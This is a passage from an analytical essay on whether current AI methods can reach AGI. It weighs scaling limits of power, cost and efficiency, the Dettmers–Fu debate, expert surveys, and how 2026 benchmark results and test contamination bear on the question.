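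The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. In the same year, Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Drawing 16 gigawatts for a whole year would use 140 terawatt-hours, about 15% of the IEA's projection for data centres and less than half a per cent of the world's electricity. The world can generate that much, but it is harder to deliver the output of up to 16 large nuclear reactors to one site, or a few linked sites, within a few years. The IEA warned that slow grid connections could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

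Money sets a firmer limit. The IEA put worldwide investment in data centres at $580 billion for 2025, more than the world spent on oil supply. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate a single run would cost about $80 billion in 2032 and over $6 trillion in 2037, roughly a fifth of the yearly output of the United States. Growth at this pace therefore has to end, probably within about a decade. After that, further progress would have to come mostly from cheaper hardware and better methods.

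### Gains in efficiency

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Anson Ho and colleagues, also at Epoch, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At the central rate, better methods alone would take a little over four years to match a 91-fold increase in computation. At the ends of the range, it would take less than three years or more than seven.

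Researchers also disagree about why efficiency has improved. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and added others from the literature. Together these explained a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas the earlier estimate implied 22,000-fold. They traced most of the difference to innovations whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to transformers from an older kind of network. If they are right, efficiency has improved quickly partly because models were growing, and it would improve more slowly once they stopped. Forecasts that assume algorithmic progress will continue at its old rate after computation levels off may therefore be too optimistic.

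### Dettmers's argument

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, makes the most ambitious case from physical limits. Dettmers is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. He is no sceptic about the usefulness of AI: in a later post he recommends that agents write more than 90% of all code and text, and reports that a model produced over 95% of the essay's wording from his dictation. The argument runs as follows:

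1. Computation is physical. Arithmetic keeps getting cheaper, but moving data to the place where the arithmetic happens does not keep pace, so memory limits what a chip can do. The transformer is already close to the best design under these conditions.
2. In every field, "linear progress needs exponential resources". Resources get in one another's way, and new ideas mostly refine old ones.
3. Graphics processors used to improve fast enough to offset this. Their performance for the price peaked around 2018, and since then manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory and numbers with 16, then 8, then 4 bits.
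4. These features are nearly exhausted. Better ways of connecting processors will run out around 2026 or 2027, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".
5. AGI would have to do physical work as well, and data from the physical world are too expensive to collect.
6. A machine that improved itself would face the same diminishing returns, so it could not escape these limits.

Dettmers concludes that AGI "as commonly conceived" will not happen.

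If each halving of the error counts as one unit of progress, the principle in step 2 fits the scaling law, because each further unit multiplies the cost by 50 to 90. "Exponential" here therefore describes the same diminishing returns and doesn't mean that the problem is intractable.

Step 1 sets no limit below the human level. Dettmers argues that human brains have reached a physical limit too, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a larger one. Even if that is right, existing human brains have general intelligence, and each uses about 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million of them. The claim about transformers is also about how well they use a chip, not how much they learn from each example. A child hears something like 100 million words by adolescence, while the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 150,000 times as many tokens.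 Children also have other experience and start with an evolved brain, but the gap leaves room for a method that learns more from less data.

Physical work is not one of the cognitive tasks that define AGI, but Dettmers uses a wider definition that includes it. His evidence concerns cost and demand, namely that useful robot data are expensive and that many remaining jobs, such as folding laundry, are not worth automating.

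The argument therefore depends on the remaining steps, 3 and 4, which are about prices and dates. If they are correct, they establish a resource limit: developers who use current methods on current kinds of hardware will soon be unable to afford much more improvement. Dettmers himself writes that he believes in scaling laws and expects further scaling to improve performance. Nothing in the essay supports the stronger claims of impossibility or intractability, so its title goes far beyond its argument.

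### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, replied within days in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he makes three main points. First, leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. Second, the models available at the time had trained on older hardware, so clusters of more than 100,000 newer processors had yet to show their effect. Third, existing models already help with difficult work, such as writing fast code for graphics processors. Together AI sells computing on such processors, so it has an interest in the answer, as its promise of another order of magnitude in performance suggests.

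The first point is a good answer to the claim that hardware improvements are nearly exhausted. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% would multiply useful computation by 2.5, and training with 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers could double it again. But developers can make each of these gains only once. By the 2022 scaling law, a tenfold increase in computation lowers the reducible error by about 30%. The gains Fu describes would therefore delay the limit by a few years, but each further improvement would still require a steep increase in computation, which is Dettmers's better point.

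Other estimates fall between Dettmers's and Fu's. Epoch found in 2024 that the arithmetic available per dollar was still rising by about 30% a year, which contradicts the idea that it stopped improving in 2018. But at that rate, a 91-fold increase would take about 17 years from cheaper chips alone. The two men debated again in January 2026, in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed unused performance. They also mean different things by AGI. Fu's third point is evidence that current models are useful, which Dettmers accepts, but it doesn't show that these models will come to do everything people can.

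### Researchers who expect AGI from other methods

Some of the best-known critics of current methods think AGI, or something beyond it, is coming. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that models trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence. He has also repeatedly said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain.

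LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people learn about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes over that time. That is at least as much data as all the text in a large training set, which no person could read in a thousand lifetimes. However, raw bytes are a poor measure of information, since most of what the eye sees is nearly the same as a moment before. People blind from birth also develop general intelligence, which suggests that this visual data is not essential.

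Another argument is that errors accumulate as answers get longer. If each token has a probability e of making an answer wrong, the chance that n tokens contain no such error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1% and n at 1,000, this is only 37%. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. Reasoning models can detect a mistake and revise their work, so the formula does not describe them well.

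LeCun proposes instead a system that learns to predict what will happen in the world in abstract terms, rather than predicting every pixel, and uses those predictions to plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company to build it. He objects to one family of methods, and the two arguments above do not show that even this family is intractable.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, helped bring about the growth in scale. In December 2024 he told a conference that pre-training in its familiar form would end, because computation was growing while the supply of internet data was not. On Patel's podcast in November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He thought current methods would keep improving for a while and then level off short of the goal.

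Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student who practises for only 100 hours does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. Sutskever expects it will take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person does. He therefore thinks a better learning principle can fix the shortfall, and he takes human learning as evidence that one exists.

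### The AAAI survey

The most often cited evidence of expert doubt is a survey in *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), the report of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer, and just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, perhaps those with the strongest views. The answers also date from before March 2025.

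The wording of the question matters more, because it was about scaling up "current AI approaches", not about whether AGI is possible. Someone who expects AGI from current approaches plus one or two new ideas could therefore answer "very unlikely". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the question, since "current AI approaches" covers more than language models. Other answers suggest what respondents thought was missing. On a separate question, 62% of those who answered estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. In its own chapter on embodied AI, the panel sees "no intrinsic obstacles" to agents with human-level performance.

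In a larger survey in 2023, nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The two surveys had different respondents and definitions, but their results are compatible, because researchers can doubt that more scale is enough and still expect someone to find what is missing within a few decades.

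### Researchers who expect current methods to suffice

The simplest counterargument extrapolates from recent trends. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that computation and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of about 10,000 times over four years, and he expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents. Under the 2022 scaling law, a 10,000-fold gain would cut the reducible loss to about a quarter. Whether this would be enough for AGI depends on the unknown relation between loss and ability, which Aschenbrenner judged mostly by how much earlier models had improved.

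*The case for AGI by 2030*, an article by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a more conditional version of this argument. Todd identifies four sources of progress: larger base models, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and better tools for agents. He expects them to continue until around 2028 to 2030, when money, power, chips and the supply of researchers start to limit progress. In his view, either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows considerably. He accepts much the same resource limit as Dettmers, but places it later and is more optimistic about what developers will achieve before it.

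Forecasts from company leaders vary even within Google. The ITU report quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as aiming for AGI before 2030. In 2025, Demis Hassabis gave a range of five to ten years and thought AGI would require a few major breakthroughs beyond current language models, which puts him closer to Sutskever than to Aschenbrenner. Some forecasts also use a lower standard, which a system could meet and still be unable to learn a job. A reader's comment on Todd's article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying in 2023 that within two or three years a model might resemble "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation.

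AI companies pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they will not. He expects slow progress in the short term and enormous progress later. However, the effort could be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job, because companies can profit from these skills in the meantime, and the skills might help to produce models that learn this way.

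That last possibility is the basis of another route to AGI, in which current methods only have to produce systems that are good enough at AI research to help find a better method. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI systems taking over programming and then research within a few years, though they have since revised their dates. If this happens, AGI could arrive soon even if LeCun and Sutskever are right that current methods fall short.

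The speedup from using AI to do AI research depends partly on the same scarce resources. Researchers test ideas by training models, and an AI system doing research would have to do the same. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, even instant thinking and programming would only double its speed. AI systems might get past that limit by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. A shortage of chips or power would still slow the search for new methods as well as the scaling of current ones.

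## How test results bear on the two claims

If developers work on current training methods for another ten years and don't get AGI, the failure would do almost nothing to settle whether these methods are too slow or AGI is impossible, because people on both sides expected it. But a single AGI, built by any method, would refute the claim that no machine can have general intelligence. Progress short of AGI refutes only claims that such progress was impossible. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, it refuted those who had said that no computer could, but not Lucas or Penrose, whose arguments are compatible with a computer winning at chess.

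### An example with invented numbers

Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods can produce AGI, a 40% chance that only other methods can, and a 20% chance that no method can. All the numbers in this example are invented.

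If current methods suffice, there might still be a 25% chance that ten years is too short. If they don't suffice, they are certain to fail, whether or not another method could succeed. Multiplying each original probability by the corresponding chance of ten years of failure gives 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, which rescale to 14%, 57% and 29%. Each row below the first shows how one piece of evidence changes the original probabilities.

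| Evidence | Current methods suffice | Only another method could | No method could |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Current methods fail for ten years | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| A system passes a hard test about which impossibility arguments predict nothing | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| A system passes a hard test that those arguments made unlikely | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Current methods produce AGI | 100% | 0% | 0% |

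Ten years of failure raises the probability of impossibility from 20% to 29%, but only because it counts against current methods. It is still twice as probable that another method could work as that none could. Only evidence about other methods would change that ratio. If researchers had spent a century trying many different methods, with an 80% chance of success if any could work, failure would shift the odds that another method could work from 2 to 1 in favour to 5 to 2 against. AI researchers have tried many methods over about seventy years, but mostly with a tiny fraction of today's computing power, so those failures are weaker evidence that no method could work.

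For the hard test, the table assumes that a pass has a probability of 0.8 if current methods suffice and 0.4 if only another method could produce AGI. If the impossibility arguments have no bearing on the test, a pass also has a probability of 0.4 if AGI is impossible, and the ratio between the last two columns doesn't change. If the arguments imply that a pass has a probability of only 0.1, a pass lowers the probability of impossibility to 4%. A test result therefore counts against impossibility only to the extent that its defenders committed to a prediction beforehand.

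### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan a solution. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. In the April 2026 revision of its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

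That score comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves, and with this one the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

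Astra also learned from little experience. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected that even a system able to solve the games might need far more exploration than people do.

These results refute the idea that current methods can't produce a system that learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do. They don't show that AGI has been achieved, and ARC Prize doesn't claim they do. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of human life lacks.

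### Research mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

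Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. But the errors can't account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would have meant only about 9% on the rest.

Memorisation is harder to rule out for OpenAI's FrontierMath result, because the company paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems and solutions. Even without memorisation, the result would measure how well a model solves problems that mathematicians had already posed and solved, which is a different task from choosing a question worth asking.

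### Long tasks and the limits of measurement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to their times. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

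In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. If a model solves most of the longest tasks in the set, the task length at which its success rate falls to half lies beyond the data, and one or two more failures could move the estimate by many hours. This limit on the measurement was not evidence that the models had stopped improving.

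METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports rapid improvement and also finds that the models are getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that models such as Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

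A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Suppose a model completes half of all 40-hour tasks, and its chance of making a mistake that ruins the task is the same in every hour of work. It would then complete 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of tasks that take about 35 minutes. Real failure rates may not follow this pattern, and people also fail at long tasks. But a model that completes week-long projects half the time could still be too unreliable to work unsupervised for an afternoon.

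### Work that requires judgment

METR's tasks mostly have results that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in their jobs. He points to OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks, where the horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but evidence of this kind could show that current methods are falling behind.

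METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

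*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and experiments by itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, additional computing time for experiments and access to the web. It was asked to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the researchers who had written the original paper then reviewed the result.

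The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed promising ideas, similar to those in the original papers, and then dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar results.

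Most educated adults could not write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference either, so these rejections don't show that the agents lack the general intelligence of an ordinary person. But some of their mistakes were more basic. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. They spent less than half their budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. When automated reviewers pointed out faults, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also ignored a strict page limit, which a competent office worker can follow.

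The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But anonymous review can also mislead because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, developers can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If a poor paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give a 64% chance of at least one acceptance.

Other evidence suggests that AI is already useful in research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because the published version leaves out some key findings. The estimate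 is compatible with the rejected papers, because agents can speed up research by doing the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the results.

Weak judgment could be a limit of current methods or a problem that the next few models will overcome. It doesn't help decide whether AGI is impossible, because we would expect to see it both if AGI were impossible and if AGI required another method.

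### Flawed tests and memorised answers

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores are poor evidence of general ability because models may have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public projects, on which leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after an audit found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. The auditors also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs.

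Memorised solutions raise scores, while tests that reject correct programs lower them. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. If none of these could be solved without having seen the answers, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen them would score about 84%. A score near 80% could therefore come from an excellent programmer or from a weaker one who had memorised solutions.

Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared. Its designers tried to limit contamination, but they also chose longer and harder problems, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this difficulty explains some of the gap.

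Multiple-choice tests have similar problems. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid one of the wrong options in published questions, and some commercial models could guess its wording. Knowing the subject helps much less with guessing the exact wording of a wrong option than with finding the right answer, so the models had probably seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination.

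Selective reporting can also inflate scores. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. If 20 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each one's rating up or down by 10 points, the highest-rated version will appear about 19 points better than it is.

Contamination is a less likely explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 results. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, although they pass through the companies' servers during testing. As it plays, Astra takes notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, which suggests it works the games out instead of recalling solutions. Companies can still train their models on similar games, so the scores show an ability to learn new games of a familiar kind.

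Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests don't support their thesis, since an audit shows only that a particular test can't establish a particular ability. They also accept that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more slowly. In the invented example, their objection weakens the evidence that current methods are enough, but it doesn't make it more likely that AGI is impossible relative to another method succeeding.

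Landgrebe and Smith do predict, however, that machines will fail if testers keep renewing their tests with unseen material from non-ergodic processes and prevent developers from optimising for them. Non-ergodic processes are, roughly, those whose history is not a reliable sample of what they might do. ARC-AGI-3 uses unseen material, but its games are too regular to count as non-ergodic. To make the prediction useful, Landgrebe and Smith would have to specify a test that people can pass and say in advance how badly machines will do.

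They think *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, already provides such evidence. It found that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero as puzzles got larger. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, or more than a million with 20. A model that has to write out every move will eventually run out of space, however well it understands the puzzle. Models also failed at some puzzles with much shorter solutions, so length isn't the whole explanation. But the models were from early 2025, and the puzzles had fixed rules, like the games in ARC-AGI-3. If failure at such puzzles supports the prediction, Astra's success at unfamiliar games should count against it.

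### Whether performance can scale up

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up" to the complexity of real human situations. They apply this to both human-level and human-like systems, but the two need different tests. For example, Astra was more efficient than people at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which made it better at them but also, in that respect, unlike people. A machine could surpass people at every cognitive task and still behave differently from them. It would then be an AGI, and the prediction about human-likeness would still be correct.

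Failing a test of human-likeness would not be strong evidence for the theorem either. Developers train assistants to be correct, polite and tireless, which most people are not. Judges might therefore easily tell an assistant from a person even if it were fairly simple to train a system to imitate people. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish doesn't play like a person, because nobody trained it to.

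Language models before this extra training are a better test, because their task is to predict what people wrote. If the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next token, they exceed guessing by far more than the small margin the theorem requires. The scaling law gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token. A random guess from its vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would be right 0.003% of the time. Models also tend to predict better when given more of the preceding text, although a longer text is a more complex situation by the theorem's measure.

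Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that people do much more than add one token to a text. A model might predict each token well and still behave less and less like a person over a long conversation or a month of work. The objection is reasonable, and longer tests could settle it. Researchers could collect several people's responses to each of many situations, add a response from a machine trained to imitate people, and measure how often judges identify the machine. They could then repeat the test with longer and more complicated situations. If the machine remained about as hard to pick out as another person, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. If it became easy to identify however much computation developers used, that would support the prediction, at least for the methods tried.

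The researchers would have to agree on the test beforehand. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". If they can always give that reply, no result can count against them. A clear success would refute what they infer about AI from the theorem, but not the theorem itself.

### What counts as a current method

In 2023 developers relied mainly on pre-training, followed by adjustments based on example answers and human preferences. From late 2024 they added large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and much longer reasoning. By 2026 they also relied on software that manages a model's memory during long tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations,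 neither of which changes the model's weights. The newest systems also divide work among many agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system.

A limit on one year's training methods may therefore not apply to the next year's. For example, the fixed-depth limit on transformers stopped mattering for many tasks once models could write out intermediate steps. Similarly, the researchers in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling up "current AI approaches" would produce AGI answered before March 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old. Some of them might still give the same answer, but "current AI approaches" would now refer to different systems.

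Developers still use gradients to train the weights, so any limit that applies to all gradient-based training would still hold. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. This difficulty could explain why models do worse at judgment, and it may be the most important limit on current training methods. Developers might overcome it by finding better ways to assess such work, or they might need a different way of learning.

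The claim that current methods will reach AGI also becomes impossible to disprove if every new technique counts as a "current method" once it works. A testable version would name the techniques, the task and the date. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2028 a system trained only on text and checkable rewards will write a paper that the reviewers in a study like Kirgis and colleagues' would accept.
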